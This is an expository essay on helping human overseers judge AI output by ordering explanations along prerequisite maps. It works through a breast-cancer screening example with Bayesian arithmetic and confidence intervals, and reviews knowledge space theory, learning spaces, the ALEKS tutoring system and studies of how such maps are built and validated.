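# Ordering AI explanations so that human overseers understand them

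## What a person must know to judge an AI's output

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) as deliberately monitoring a system's operation and output, and intervening when professional judgement, established criteria or the law call for action. An overseer is a person who must decide whether an AI's output is correct and acceptable. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), the job typically goes to domain experts, who can judge the accuracy of the output, or to specialists trained in detecting AI failures. Either may lack the knowledge needed to judge a particular output. For example, a radiologist has the expertise to check an AI's reading of a scan, but may not know enough to check its statistical case for a new scanning programme.

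Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that their overseers can understand what the systems can and cannot do. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the Act does not clearly specify how much understanding is enough. They also know of no published assurance regime for the most advanced AI that requires proof of human understanding before development can continue.

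Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on tasks where the systems may outperform their supervisors. The term's meaning has varied slightly. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues used it to mean making effective use of limited human attention. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) emphasized systems that may exceed their supervisors in most of the relevant skills. Limited attention and limited knowledge call for different remedies, and teaching helps mainly with knowledge. Bodkin and colleagues think the volume of AI output will overwhelm reviewers long before the output becomes too hard for experts to understand. If they are right, better explanations solve only part of the problem.

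Knowledge also doesn't help an overseer who never sees the relevant facts. Gaube and colleagues list three conditions for successful monitoring: the information must be available, the overseer must notice it, and the overseer must interpret it correctly. Background knowledge matters most for interpretation. It consists mostly of prerequisites, which are things a person must know or be able to do before learning or judging something else. Sequencing means choosing the order in which to explain or practise the material.

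### An AI recommends a screening test

Suppose a health authority asks an AI system whether to offer a breast cancer screening test to every woman of a certain age. The system recommends the test and gives a page of reasons. An official with no training in statistics has to approve the recommendation or send it back.

The page begins with three figures that *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* adapts from a well-known problem about mammograms. One per cent of the women have breast cancer. The chance of a positive result is 80% for a woman who has it and 9.6% for a woman who does not. To read these figures, the official needs to understand proportions and, above all, to be in the habit of asking what each percentage is a percentage of.

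The next concept is conditional probability, the chance of one thing given that another is true. The 80% is the chance that a woman with cancer tests positive, but a woman who has just tested positive wants to know the chance that she has cancer. Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of those test positive. Of the 9,900 without cancer, about 950 also test positive. So 80 of the roughly 1,030 women who test positive, or 7.8%, have cancer.

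The official should also ask where the 80% came from. If the study included only 25 women with cancer, of whom 20 tested positive, another 25 women might have produced 18 positives, or 23, by chance. This is called sampling variation, and a confidence interval expresses it as a range. The usual 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true figure in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. For 20 out of 25 the interval runs from about 61% to 91%, and for 2,000 out of 2,500 it runs from 78% to 82%. With the small study, the test could therefore miss anywhere from 9 to 39 of every 100 cancers. The 7.8% would change little, staying between about 6% and 9%, because false alarms make up most of the positive results either way.

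These four ideas form a small prerequisite map, a record of which ideas depend on which others. Conditional probability depends on proportions, since it is a proportion within a subgroup. Sampling variation also depends on proportions, and confidence intervals depend on sampling variation. Only three of the 24 possible teaching orders respect all of these links. Even a map this small is open to dispute. A confidence interval describes what would happen over many samples given some true value, so a strict teacher might want to cover conditional probability before confidence intervals, which would leave two orders.

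None of this is easy for most people. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. In it, 4% of participants solved problems like the mammogram one when the text gave probabilities, and 24% did when it gave counts, such as 80 out of 100 women. Presenting the same facts as counts helped a lot, but about three quarters of participants still failed. A real overseer would also need more than four ideas. *Prioritisation of Informed Health Choices (IHC) key concepts* (Agaba, Chesire and colleagues, 2023) works from a list of 49 concepts for judging claims about treatments, including that small studies may mislead and that earlier detection of a disease is not necessarily better.

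### Feeling, restating, answering, catching

After reading the AI's page of reasons, the official may feel that it makes sense, or may be able to repeat it, answer new questions about it, or find a mistake in it. People often call each of these "understanding", and studies of AI explanations differ in which one they measure.

The feeling of understanding is the easiest to produce. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts of how various AI systems had reached their decisions, with and without a written explanation by a language model. The explanations raised participants' ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale. The study included no objective test of understanding, so the gain may reflect better understanding or only more confidence. People can overestimate how well they understand something. In experiments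 by Rozenblit and Keil, which *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes, people rated their understanding of everyday devices such as zippers, then rated it lower after writing out step by step how some of them work. The official may likewise feel that a fluent explanation is clear, then be unable to tell a colleague what the 80% is a percentage of.

Suppose the official gets past that and can repeat that 80 of every 1,030 positive results are real, but the colleague then asks about younger women, of whom only one in a thousand has the disease. The memorised sentence doesn't answer this, so the official must understand the method well enough to count again: of 10,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, against about 959 false alarms, so fewer than one positive result in a hundred is real. Mathematics teachers are familiar with this gap between repeating a statement and being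 able to use it. *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026) describes students who learn to state the formal definition of a limit but cannot use it to decide whether a function satisfies it.

Comprehension here means answering such questions without help, but a person who can do that can still miss an error. Another argument further down the AI's page is that the test saves lives, because women whose cancer it found were more likely to be alive five years later than women who went to a doctor with symptoms. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion does not follow. A woman might have a cancer that will kill her at 70 regardless of treatment. If symptoms reveal it at 67, she survives three years. If screening reveals it at 63, she survives seven and counts as a five-year survivor, though she dies at the same age. Screening also finds some cancers that would never have done harm, and those patients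 add to the number of survivors. *Can facts trump unconditional trust?* cites a national survey of 412 American primary care physicians in which 76% took better five-year survival as proof that a screening test saves lives, even though they were judging claims in their own field.

The official's colleague asked a question that pointed to the relevant idea, but an error in an AI's output comes with no such hint. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, distinguishes the ability to apply a rule when told to from the ability to recognise, unprompted, that a new claim calls for it. According to Osano, some checks are quick and limited in scope, while others require nearly the competence needed to do the work oneself. For example, a calculator is enough to confirm that 80 divided by 1,030 is 7.8%, but recognising that five-year survival is the wrong thing to compare takes close to the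 knowledge needed to design the study.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the four achievements do not each depend on the one before. The researchers showed 200 people curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, highlighting the part of each curve that had supposedly determined its class. One group saw fully correct highlighting. For the others, the highlighting was shifted, so that in the worst case only 55% of it covered the right place. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted how the AI would classify 20 new curves. Those with the worst highlighting were right 52.5% of the time, hardly better than chance, yet 37% of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked. People can evidently also predict well without being able to explain the AI's rule. With fully correct highlighting, 23 people got at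 least 16 of the 20 right, but only 12 of them could name the rule. The other 11 named a wrong rule or none, though the researchers acknowledge that some may have lacked the words for an abstract shape.

An overseer's success ultimately depends on judgement accuracy, which is how often they accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones. Studies should report these two rates separately, because if 90 of 100 AI recommendations are sound, an official who approves everything is right 90% of the time but catches no errors. An overseer can also reach a correct verdict without judging the output. Trattner counts only a person's own attempt to test the evidence as a check, so a verdict copied from an assistant does not qualify even when it is right. He also considers withholding judgement a proper response, alongside accepting and rejecting. For example, if the only trial of a sports drink studied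 trained athletes, it cannot show whether the drink helps people who rarely exercise.

### The chain from order to judgement

The case for putting explanations in a good order, so that overseers judge AI better, depends on three claims.

- Mapping: researchers can record, accurately enough to be useful, which items of knowledge a judgement depends on and how those items depend on one another.
- Ordering: people who meet material in an order that respects those dependencies understand more of it than people who meet the same material in another order.
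- Judgement: overseers who understand more accept more of the correct outputs and reject more of the wrong ones.

The evidence for mapping comes from mathematics (the theory of knowledge spaces), panels of experts, textbooks and records of learners' answers. *EduGraph* (2026) presents a large map of school subjects, with 5,269 concepts and 4,882 prerequisite links, and *PACE* (2026) presents one for training emergency call-takers, with 1,053 nodes and 1,283 links. It is less clear whether these maps are accurate. *EduGraph* found that 15.9% of the concept pairs that different publishers teach in the same school year are taught in opposite orders. Either order may work for those pairs, or some of the textbooks may be wrong, and we can't determine which by counting textbooks.

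Questions about ordering need evidence from experiments that give people the same material in different sequences, and from trials of tutoring software that chooses what each learner sees next. Most of these studies took place in schools and universities, where learners have weeks, while an overseer may have minutes. The best evidence on judgement comes from experiments in which overseers accept or reject outputs whose correctness the researchers already know. These include "sandwiching" experiments, which set tasks that specialists can do but the overseers cannot do on their own. Records of programmers reviewing real code add evidence from ordinary work, though the conditions were not controlled.

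Reading these experiments requires understanding random assignment, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. If officials could choose whether to take a statistics course, the keen ones would sign up, and they might have judged better even without it. Assigning officials by coin toss spreads keenness, age and prior knowledge roughly evenly between the groups, so a later difference too large to be explained by luck must come from the course.

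Effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, people with fully correct highlighting averaged 0.690 and people with the worst highlighting averaged 0.525. Dividing the difference of 0.165 by the combined standard deviation of about 0.19 gives an effect size of about 0.87. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average member of the better group would score higher than about 80% of the other group. But the better group split into people who did very well and people who stayed near chance, so its average can be misleading.

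Even if all three claims in the chain were true, a better order could improve judgement only slightly. Suppose, for illustration, that a better order raises comprehension by 0.3 standard deviations, and that each standard deviation of comprehension raises judgement accuracy by 0.2 standard deviations. On the simplest assumptions, the better order then raises judgement accuracy by 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06 standard deviations. A study would need about 4,400 people in each group to have the customary 80% chance of detecting that effect.

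No single study tests the whole chain, but three trials in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda come closest. *Effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention after 1 year* (Chesire, Mugisha and colleagues, 2024) combines their results. The researchers randomly assigned 244 schools either to teach ten lessons on nine concepts for judging health claims or to carry on as usual. A panel of judges had helped choose the concepts from the list of 49 and had rated how early each should come. At the end of the term, 58.1% of students in the schools that taught the lessons passed a test on the concepts, compared with 25.7% in the other schools. A year later the figures were 52.6% and 28.7%, although 27% of the students had dropped out of the study by then.

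The researchers also asked ten students from each school to recall a health claim they had come across in the past week. Among students who correctly identified the claim and what it was based on, 61.6% in the teaching schools assessed its reliability correctly, against 41.8% in the others. More of the taught students got through the earlier questions, so the two groups compared were no longer formed by chance alone, which weakens the comparison. Still, it is evidence that teaching people the right concepts can improve their judgement of claims they meet outside the classroom. The trials involved no AI, and they cannot show whether the order of the lessons mattered, because the comparison schools had no such lessons. Testing that would have required a third group of schools that taught the same ten lessons in a different order.

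## The mathematics of prerequisite maps

In 1985 Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne published the first paper on knowledge space theory, which describes a person's knowledge as a set of mastered items instead of a test score. They thought scores were too coarse. The SAT, an American college admission test, scores students from 200 to 800 in steps of ten, so it has only 61 possible results. Doignon and Falmagne (2015), in *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces*, give an example with 37 types of algebra problem. Their map allows 217 different combinations of exactly 25 mastered types. A conventional test would presumably give students with any of these combinations the same mark, though they may need different lessons next.

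### Items and states

An item is one unit in a prerequisite map, tested by a question or task. Doignon and Falmagne treat an item as a type of problem, such as solving a quadratic equation, rather than one particular equation. A test can therefore use a fresh example each time, so that remembering an old answer doesn't help.

The official who has to approve or reject the AI's screening recommendation needs five items:

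- a: proportions
- b: sampling variation
- c: conditional probability
- d: confidence intervals
- e: judging the AI's claim

As before, b and c need a, and d needs b. In addition, e needs both c and d.

A knowledge state is the set of items a person has mastered at a given time. If the map is right, nobody has mastered d alone, because confidence intervals need sampling variation. Of the 32 subsets of the five items, only eight contain every prerequisite of the items in them: ∅ (the empty set), {a}, {a, b}, {a, c}, {a, b, c}, {a, b, d}, {a, b, c, d} and {a, b, c, d, e}. A learner who masters one item at a time and stays within these states can follow only three of the 120 possible orders: a b c d e, a b d c e and a c b d e. These differ only in when the learner masters conditional probability (c).

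A collection of states that includes the empty set and the full set is a knowledge space if the union of any two states is also a state. For example, the union of {a, c} and {a, b, d} is {a, b, c, d}, which is on the list. Eppstein (2008), in *Learning Sequences*, justifies this rule by imagining two people who pool their knowledge. If one official understands conditional probability and another understands confidence intervals, a third could plausibly understand both.

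### Smoothness and consistency

Doignon and Falmagne concede that their original conditions were not obviously a sound account of learning. Around 2002, Falmagne proposed two axioms that are easier to interpret. A structure that satisfies both is called a learning space.

- Smoothness: if state K is part of a larger state L, a learner can get from K to L by mastering one item at a time, and is in a state on the map after every step.
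- Consistency: if a learner in state K is ready to learn an item, a learner in any larger state L either knows that item already or is ready to learn it.

Eric Cosyn and Hasan Uzun then proved that learning spaces are exactly the knowledge spaces in which learners can move between states one item at a time. Part of the proof shows that the union of two states in a learning space is also a state. In the example, {a, c} and {a, b, d} are states. By smoothness, a learner can build {a, b, d} in the order a, b, d. A learner at {a, c} already knows a and can add b and d in the same order. Someone who knows only a can learn b, so by consistency someone who knows a and c can too, which makes {a, b, c} a state. Someone who knows a and b can learn d, so someone who knows a, b and c can too. The union, {a, b, c, d}, is therefore a state.

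Whether smoothness holds depends largely on how finely the mapmaker divides the items. People sometimes grasp two ideas together because each helps to explain the other, and then no state contains just one of them. The mapmaker can merge the two into one item, but then the map won't show which half a struggling learner is missing. Smoothness also describes learning only as adding items, but adults often have to drop something first, such as the habit of reading the test's 80% as the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer.

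Consistency means that knowing more never stops a person from learning something new. This is plausible for a child working through a school course, but more doubtful for adults, who bring habits from other work. For example, better five-year survival in a randomized trial is good evidence that a treatment works. A doctor who has learned to trust survival figures in such trials may find it harder than a novice to see why they mislead for screening. This might help explain why survival figures misled so many of the American physicians surveyed, though the survey can't show it. If a mistaken belief blocks a new idea, a person can hold either one but not both, so the union rule fails as well.

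One map may not fit every learner. *A Mathematical Theory of Understanding* (Taşkesen, 2026) starts from rules about what an individual learner needs before each concept, and proves that the states such a learner can reach always form a learning space. Two learners may follow different rules. In one example, two learners can count, and both need addition and the idea of objects in rows and columns before they can learn multiplication. One must learn addition before rows and columns, and the other must learn them in the opposite order. A map that combined their states would show both topics as open to anyone who can count, though each learner is ready for only one. A lesson for the pair would take four steps, instead of the three each would need alone: addition, rows and columns, addition again, then multiplication. With many types of learner, a common course can be slower than individual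 teaching by a factor proportional to the number of types. However, the example is invented, and experiments are needed to find out how much adults differ in this way.

### What a person is ready to learn next

The outer fringe of a state is the set of items a person in that state is ready to learn next. The inner fringe is the set of items the person could have learned last, meaning that removing any one of them leaves another state. For example, an official who knows proportions and sampling variation is ready to learn conditional probability or confidence intervals, and must have learned sampling variation last.

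| State | Inner fringe | Outer fringe |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | none | a |
| {a} | a | b, c |
| {a, b} | b | c, d |
| {a, c} | c | b |
| {a, b, c} | b, c | d |
| {a, b, d} | d | c |
| {a, b, c, d} | c, d | e |
| {a, b, c, d, e} | e | none |

In a learning space, a state's two fringes identify it (Doignon and Falmagne's Fringe Theorem). A teacher can therefore replace a list of several hundred mastered items with two much shorter lists without losing information.

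The outer fringe alone is enough to identify a state. Suppose two states, K and L, have the same outer fringe, and L contains an item that K lacks. By the union rule and smoothness, a learner in K could reach the union of K and L by learning one item at a time, starting with an item from L. That first item is in K's outer fringe, so it is also in L's. But L already contains it, and an outer fringe includes only items the person has not yet learned. So L cannot contain an item that K lacks. By the same argument, K cannot contain an item that L lacks, so K and L are the same state.

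ALEKS, a commercial tutoring program that Falmagne and his students built on the theory, provides some evidence that fringes are useful. It offers students a choice of items from their outer fringe. Cosyn, one of its developers, and colleagues estimated a median success rate of 93% for learning the chosen item in elementary school mathematics, based on about 1.9 million attempts. This fits the theory, but Doignon and Falmagne give no success rate for items outside the fringe, so it is unclear how much of the success came from the map rather than from good lessons or easy items.

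A computer can find an outer fringe from the links alone by checking whether the person has learned all the prerequisites of each unlearned item. Language models are much less reliable when they have to guess the links. In *Benchmarking LLM Next-Step Recommendations with Knowledge Space Theory*, Steiner and Hochweber (2026) gave six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, short lists of school mathematics tasks, told them which tasks a student had mastered, and asked them to name every task the student was ready to learn. Given only descriptions of the tasks, the models named exactly the right set 61.3% of the time. Asking them to work out the links first made little difference (62.8%), but supplying the links raised the figure to 96.3%. The correct answers came from a map made for Swiss secondary schools, and some of its links may reflect the order in which those schools teach,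 so a model that disagreed with it was not necessarily wrong. Still, an AI that orders explanations for an overseer would probably do better with an explicit map than with its own guesses.

### Finding someone's state in a few questions

An examiner can find the official's state without asking about all five items, because the links between them make some questions unnecessary. Someone who can judge the claim must know the other four items, and someone who fails on proportions must fail on everything else. The best first question is about an item that half of the possible states contain. Here that is c, which is in four of the eight states, while a is in seven, b in five, d in three and e in one.

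Suppose for now that people answer a question correctly if and only if they have mastered the item. If the official gets c right, four states remain, and a question on d splits them in half. A question on e then identifies the state if the answer on d was right, and a question on b does if it was wrong. If the official gets c wrong, the next question is on b, followed by d if the answer is right and a if it is wrong. Three questions are therefore always enough. Two would not always be, since two right-or-wrong answers have only four possible combinations and there are eight states. In general, as Eppstein explains, the number of questions is roughly the base-two logarithm of the number of states, provided that each question can split the remaining states about evenly.

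These savings depend on the map being right. An official might read confidence intervals by a memorised rule without understanding sampling variation or conditional probability. The official gets c and then b wrong but a right, and the examiner records the state {a} without asking about d. Such gaps are probably more common among adults who learned statistics at work than among pupils who took the same course.

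People also make careless errors on items they have mastered and lucky guesses on items they have not, as Doignon and Falmagne call them. The examiner therefore gives every state a probability and revises it after each answer. Suppose each of the eight states starts at 1/8, or 0.125. Suppose also that people get an item wrong 10% of the time if they have mastered it, and right 20% of the time if they have not, as with a blind guess among five options. The official answers the question on c correctly.

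- For each of the four states that contain c, multiply 0.125 by 0.9, which gives 0.1125.
- For each of the four states without c, multiply 0.125 by 0.2, which gives 0.025.
- The eight results add up to 0.55. Divide each by 0.55 so that they add up to 1 again.

Each state that contains c now has a probability of about 20.5%, and each of the others about 4.5%. The chance that the official has mastered conditional probability has risen from 50% to 82%.

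Doignon and Falmagne's more general form of the rule multiplies the probability of every state that fits an answer by some number greater than one, then rescales all the probabilities. With the error rates above, the number is 4.5 for a right answer (0.9 divided by 0.2) and 8 for a wrong one (0.8 divided by 0.1). The order of the answers doesn't affect the final probabilities. The next question should be about the item whose chance of a correct answer is closest to 50%, here d. If the official gets d wrong and then b right, the most likely state is {a, b, c}, but its probability is only 55%. If answers were perfectly reliable, the same three questions would have identified the state with certainty.

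Lucky guesses make an assessment much less accurate, so Doignon and Falmagne advise against multiple-choice questions. ALEKS mostly asks students to work out and enter answers, which are very hard to guess. An overseer who can only approve or reject an output has about a 50% chance of being right by luck. With careless errors still at 10%, one correct verdict would raise the probability that the overseer has mastered the relevant item from 50% to only 64%. A few correct verdicts are therefore weak evidence that an overseer understands the material.

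ALEKS needs about 25 to 35 questions to estimate a student's state across roughly 650 items in beginning algebra. To test how well such estimates predict answers to other questions, Cosyn and colleagues added one question to each of 125,786 assessments in elementary school mathematics and left its answer out of the calculation. The correlation between having the item in one's estimated state and answering the extra question correctly was 0.58, where 1 would be perfect prediction, and 0.67 after allowing for careless errors. The estimates were informative but far from certain, even with a large map and plenty of data.

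### Two routes to the same item

In a simple dependency graph, arrows from c and d to e mean that e needs both, but sometimes either one is enough. Suppose e is only the ability to see that the AI's case is too weak to approve. The official might see this from how few of the women who test positive have cancer, which requires understanding conditional probability, or from how many cancers the test could be missing if the study was small, which requires understanding confidence intervals.

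If either route is enough, three more states become possible: {a, c, e}, {a, b, c, e} and {a, b, d, e}. This brings the total to eleven states and raises the number of learning orders from three to seven.

No simple graph produces exactly these eleven states. A graph gives each item a single set of prerequisites, so the items that any two states share must also form a state. But {a, c, e} and {a, b, d, e} share only a and e, and {a, e} would describe an official who can judge the claim without having taken either route. The closest graph requires only a before e, because a is all that the two routes share. This adds two false states, {a, e} and {a, b, e}, and an official who knows only proportions would count as ready to learn to judge the claim. Eppstein warned of this kind of mistake in the 2006 version of ALEKS, which used a simple graph.

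Doignon and Falmagne solve the problem by listing, for each item, all the smallest states that contain it. For e these are {a, c, e} and {a, b, d, e}. They proved in 1985 that such lists can describe any finite knowledge space. Eppstein instead stores a few complete learning orders and combines their beginnings. In this example, the orders a c e b d and a b d e c are enough. Combining a c from the first with a b d from the second gives the state {a, b, c, d}, and all eleven states can be formed this way. The inner fringe can't identify a state by itself, because {a, c, e} and {a, b, d, e} both have the inner fringe {e}.

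Real maps contain alternatives like these, though they can be hard to interpret. In a ten-item algebra map from ALEKS, there are two smallest states that include graphing a line from its equation. One contains graphing integer functions, and the other contains multiplying two binomials and dividing expressions with exponents. Multiplying binomials doesn't obviously help anyone draw a line. Students who can do it have probably just got far enough in the course to have learned graphing too. Steiner and Hochweber likewise distinguish prerequisites that a task really requires from those that reflect the order of a curriculum. An adult who learned the subject in some other way could lack a prerequisite of the second kind and still be able to do the task.

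### How fast the number of states grows

If n items have no links between them, every subset is a state, so there are 2ⁿ states. If the items form a single chain, there are only n + 1. Real maps fall in between. Steiner and Hochweber used two maps of seven tasks each, one with 23 states and the other with 11, compared with 128 for seven unlinked tasks and 8 for a chain.

Doignon and Falmagne count 34 states for their ten algebra items, 4,615 for 37 items, and many millions for about 650. These are small fractions of all possible subsets, since 37 items have about 137 billion. Maps with few links allow far more states. The *EduGraph* map of school subjects has 387 more concepts than prerequisite links, so it has at least 387 unconnected pieces. A learner can know any combination of these pieces, so there are at least 2³⁸⁷ states, a number with 117 digits.

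No computer can list that many states, let alone update a probability for each. According to Doignon and Falmagne, the method described above works for up to about 50 items, roughly the number in the list of 49 concepts for judging claims about treatments. The examiner has to divide a larger map. Falmagne (2008), in *Projections of a Learning Space*, proves that any selection of items from a learning space also forms a learning space. For example, a short test for the official might cover only b, c and e, which have five possible states: ∅, {b}, {c}, {b, c} and {b, c, e}. ALEKS splits a large subject into several representative groups of items and assesses them side by side. It uses each answer to update all the groups, then combines the results. Choosing the next explanation for a person whose state is already known is much easier, because the examiner can work out the outer fringe without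 listing the states.

### Best orders, partial mastery and forgetting

The official has three possible learning orders, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one. Steiner and Hochweber make the same point about outer fringes, which contain everything a learner is ready to learn but don't show what would be best to teach first.

Taşkesen offers a partial way to rank routes, which is to count their steps. In this model, each lesson teaches one concept if the learner has the prerequisites and nothing if not, however often the teacher rephrases it. Teaching a concept therefore takes at least as many lessons as the shortest route has steps. In the version of the example where e needs both c and d, every route to e takes five lessons, so counting steps doesn't help to choose between them. In the version where e needs only one of them, the route through conditional probability takes three lessons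 and the route through confidence intervals takes four. The shorter route is better only if the lessons are about equally hard, and the model doesn't measure difficulty.

The model also implies that a little teaching may achieve nothing. If a beginner needs five lessons to judge the claim, sharing forty lessons equally among ten beginners would leave all ten unable to judge it, while giving five each to eight of them would enable those eight to do so. These results depend on the assumption that learners lose anything they can't yet understand. Taşkesen acknowledges that a student might write down a formula and make sense of it later, which could reduce the number of lessons needed. An overseer can likewise turn back a page in a written explanation, so order may matter less for a document than for a lecture.

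All of this assumes that the map is certain. *The Computational Assessment Stack* (2026) criticises knowledge space systems for not allowing for doubt about the map, and for treating different ways of dividing up a subject as mutually exclusive. For example, if the strict teacher is right to put conditional probability before confidence intervals, {a, b, d} is not a state, and only seven states remain. One remedy would be to give each candidate map a probability as well. If officials kept getting b and d right and c wrong, that would then count as evidence against the strict teacher's map.

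The basic theory also assumes that a person has either mastered an item or not. But an official might solve a conditional probability problem stated in counts and fail the same problem in percentages. *On the polytomous generalization of knowledge space theory* (Stefanutti, Anselmi and colleagues, 2020) extends the theory to items with more than two levels and shows that its main theorems still hold. *Extending the Basic Local Independence Model to Polytomous Data* (Stefanutti, de Chiusole and colleagues, 2020) adds error probabilities to this graded version. If conditional probability had three levels (neither, counts only, and both) and judging the claim required the highest, the example would have eleven states instead of eight. A mapmaker could get much the same result by splitting the item in two, but this works less well for misconceptions, because a misconception need not be a step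 on the way to the right answer. *Towards a competence-based polytomous knowledge structure theory* (Stefanutti, Spoto and colleagues, 2023) links each possible response to the sets of underlying skills that could produce it, so that a particular wrong answer can reveal a particular misconception.

The axioms also describe learning without forgetting, but ALEKS students do forget. *Deep (Un)Learning* (Matayoshi, Uzun and Cosyn, 2019) reports that students' retention follows the classic forgetting curve, which falls steeply at first and then levels off. The study used more than 3.3 million assessment questions to examine what affects forgetting. In *Forgetting curves and testing effect in an adaptive learning and assessment system* (Matayoshi, Granziol and colleagues, 2018), seeing a problem in an assessment also seemed to help students learn it, so measuring a person's knowledge state may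 change it slightly.

One way to allow for forgetting comes from knowledge tracing, a family of models that estimate from a series of answers whether a student has mastered a skill. The standard version has no forgetting, so once a skill is counted as learned, even a long run of wrong answers can't change that. *How deep is knowledge tracing?* (2016) adds a probability F that the student loses the skill at each exercise on a different skill. After n such exercises, the chance of having lost it is 1 − (1 − F)ⁿ. If F is 5%, the chance after ten exercises is about 40%.

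This model treats each skill separately, but a prerequisite map would also have to specify which items people can forget first. Eppstein describes the inner fringe as the items a student may have learned most recently or knows least securely. If people forgot only these, they would move back through the same states they passed through while learning. But an official who forgot the idea of sampling variation years ago and still reads confidence intervals by habit could be in {a, c, d}, which is not on the map.

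## How prerequisite maps are built, and how accurate they are

Someone has to choose the five items and five links in the official's map. A mapmaker can do this by questioning experts, studying learners' answers, having a language model extract the links from text, or collecting the links between formal proofs. The map's accuracy is hard to judge because nobody can directly observe what a person needs to know. Researchers instead compare maps with experts' opinions, learners' answers or the output of a proof checker, and a map that matches one of these well can match another badly.

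### Questioning experts

The QUERY procedure, which Mathieu Koppen, Jean-Paul Doignon and others developed around 1990, asks experts about failure, because a teacher asked what comes before confidence intervals may just recite the syllabus. For the official's map, one question would be: "An official has just failed a problem on sampling variation. Is it practically certain that this official will also fail a problem on confidence intervals?" The expert should assume that nobody makes careless errors or lucky guesses.

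Each yes answer rules out some knowledge states. Five items have 32 subsets, and a yes to this question removes the eight that contain confidence intervals but not sampling variation. Yes answers for the other four links leave the eight states of the official's map. Some answers follow from others. If failing on proportions means failing on sampling variation, and failing on sampling variation means failing on confidence intervals, the mapmaker doesn't need to ask whether failing on proportions means failing on confidence intervals.

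Questions can also cover several failures at once, so the procedure can capture alternative routes to an item. If either conditional probability or confidence intervals is enough to see that the AI's case is weak, an official who has failed on only one of them may still see it, so the expert answers no. The expert answers yes when the official has failed on both.

Koppen and Doignon proved that every knowledge space corresponds to exactly one consistent set of answers, so an expert who answered every question correctly would produce a perfect map. But there are 75 questions for five items, 5,110 for ten, and about 28 quadrillion for 50. The answers to most of them follow from earlier answers, but the rest can still be too many to ask. Doignon and Falmagne also think experts are less reliable on questions about several failures than on questions about one. A map built only from single-failure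 questions includes every true state if the answers are right, but it may also include a great many false ones.

A wrong answer from the expert can lead the mapmaker to further wrong conclusions. Suppose the expert wrongly says that anyone who fails on conditional probability will fail on sampling variation. The mapmaker would infer that this person will also fail on confidence intervals, and would delete two of the eight states. Only one of the three learning orders would remain. *A Practical Procedure to Build a Knowledge Structure* reports that several experiments showed the limitations of relying on an expert alone under realistic conditions.

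### Inferring links from learners' answers

With enough records, a mapmaker can answer the same questions by calculating what share of the learners who failed the first item also failed the second. If the share is above some threshold, the mapmaker treats the answer as yes.

Choosing the threshold is difficult. If people who lack an item guess the answer 20% of the time, as in the earlier example, even a true link can't be expected to show a share above 80%, so a threshold of 90% would miss every link. Suppose 300 officials fail on sampling variation and 234 of them, or 78%, also fail on confidence intervals. That is close to the most a true link can be expected to show, though it may not look "practically certain". A threshold of 75% would catch this link, but if 78% of all officials fail on confidence intervals, almost any item will look like a prerequisite for them. The mapmaker therefore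 has to compare the share with the overall failure rate, and even then may pick up links that only reflect the order of the course.

Learners' answers can also be used to test an expert's map. In *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?*, Cui, Do and Sachan (2026) compared prerequisite links from New York State's mathematics standards, which contain 480 concepts, with the answers of 18,066 students to 4,118 questions. A language model matched the questions to the concepts. When students answered a question correctly, they had answered all of its mapped prerequisites correctly in 72.7% of cases. On average, they had answered 94% of the prerequisites correctly, compared with 79.6% of questions overall.

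The map fits the answers fairly well. Some of the mismatch came from the language model, which labelled only 79.3% of 400 checked questions correctly. Among the correctly labelled questions, the 72.7% figure rose to 81.6%, but these questions had about half as many prerequisites each, which makes it easier for a student to have all of them right. However, part of the fit may reflect general ability, since strong students get most questions right whether or not the links are real.

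### What ALEKS's data show

The largest body of evidence about any one set of maps comes from ALEKS. *A practical perspective on knowledge space theory* (2021), by Uzun, Doble and two colleagues, analyses this evidence. All four worked for the company that sells the program. They don't describe how the company built its maps, but refer readers to published methods, including Koppen and Doignon's.

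A typical ALEKS course has 300 to 600 items. The college placement test has 314, with about 10²³ possible states. Even if every question halved the number of remaining states, finding a student's state could take 77 questions. ALEKS asks at most 30 and labels an item uncertain if the answers don't show whether the student has mastered it.

As in the elementary school study, the researchers checked how well each assessment predicted the answer to one extra question. They also recorded how often students who started an item from their outer fringe went on to master it.

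| Course | Extra answers predicted correctly | Score from always predicting the more common result | Attempts at "ready" items that ended in mastery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth-grade mathematics | 80.1% | 60.8% | 80.9% |
| Algebra I | not reported | not reported | 84.1% |
| College algebra | 80.8% | 67.8% | 94.3% |
| College placement | 81.4% | 50.9% | not applicable |

The predictions are clearly better than guesswork. In the placement test, students correctly answered 83.8% of the extra questions on items that ALEKS classed as mastered, and 10.2% of those on items it classed as not mastered. *Assessing Mathematical Knowledge in a Learning Space*, an older study by Falmagne, Cosyn and colleagues, is consistent with this. It covered 210,102 assessments in beginning algebra, with 250 items, and found a correlation of about 0.67 between predicted and actual answers. All of its authors except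 Falmagne also worked for the company.

These figures measure the map and the questioning method together. A much simpler system that used only each student's general ability and each question's difficulty would also predict many of the answers. Uzun and Doble don't compare ALEKS with such a system, so it is unclear how much the prerequisite links contribute.

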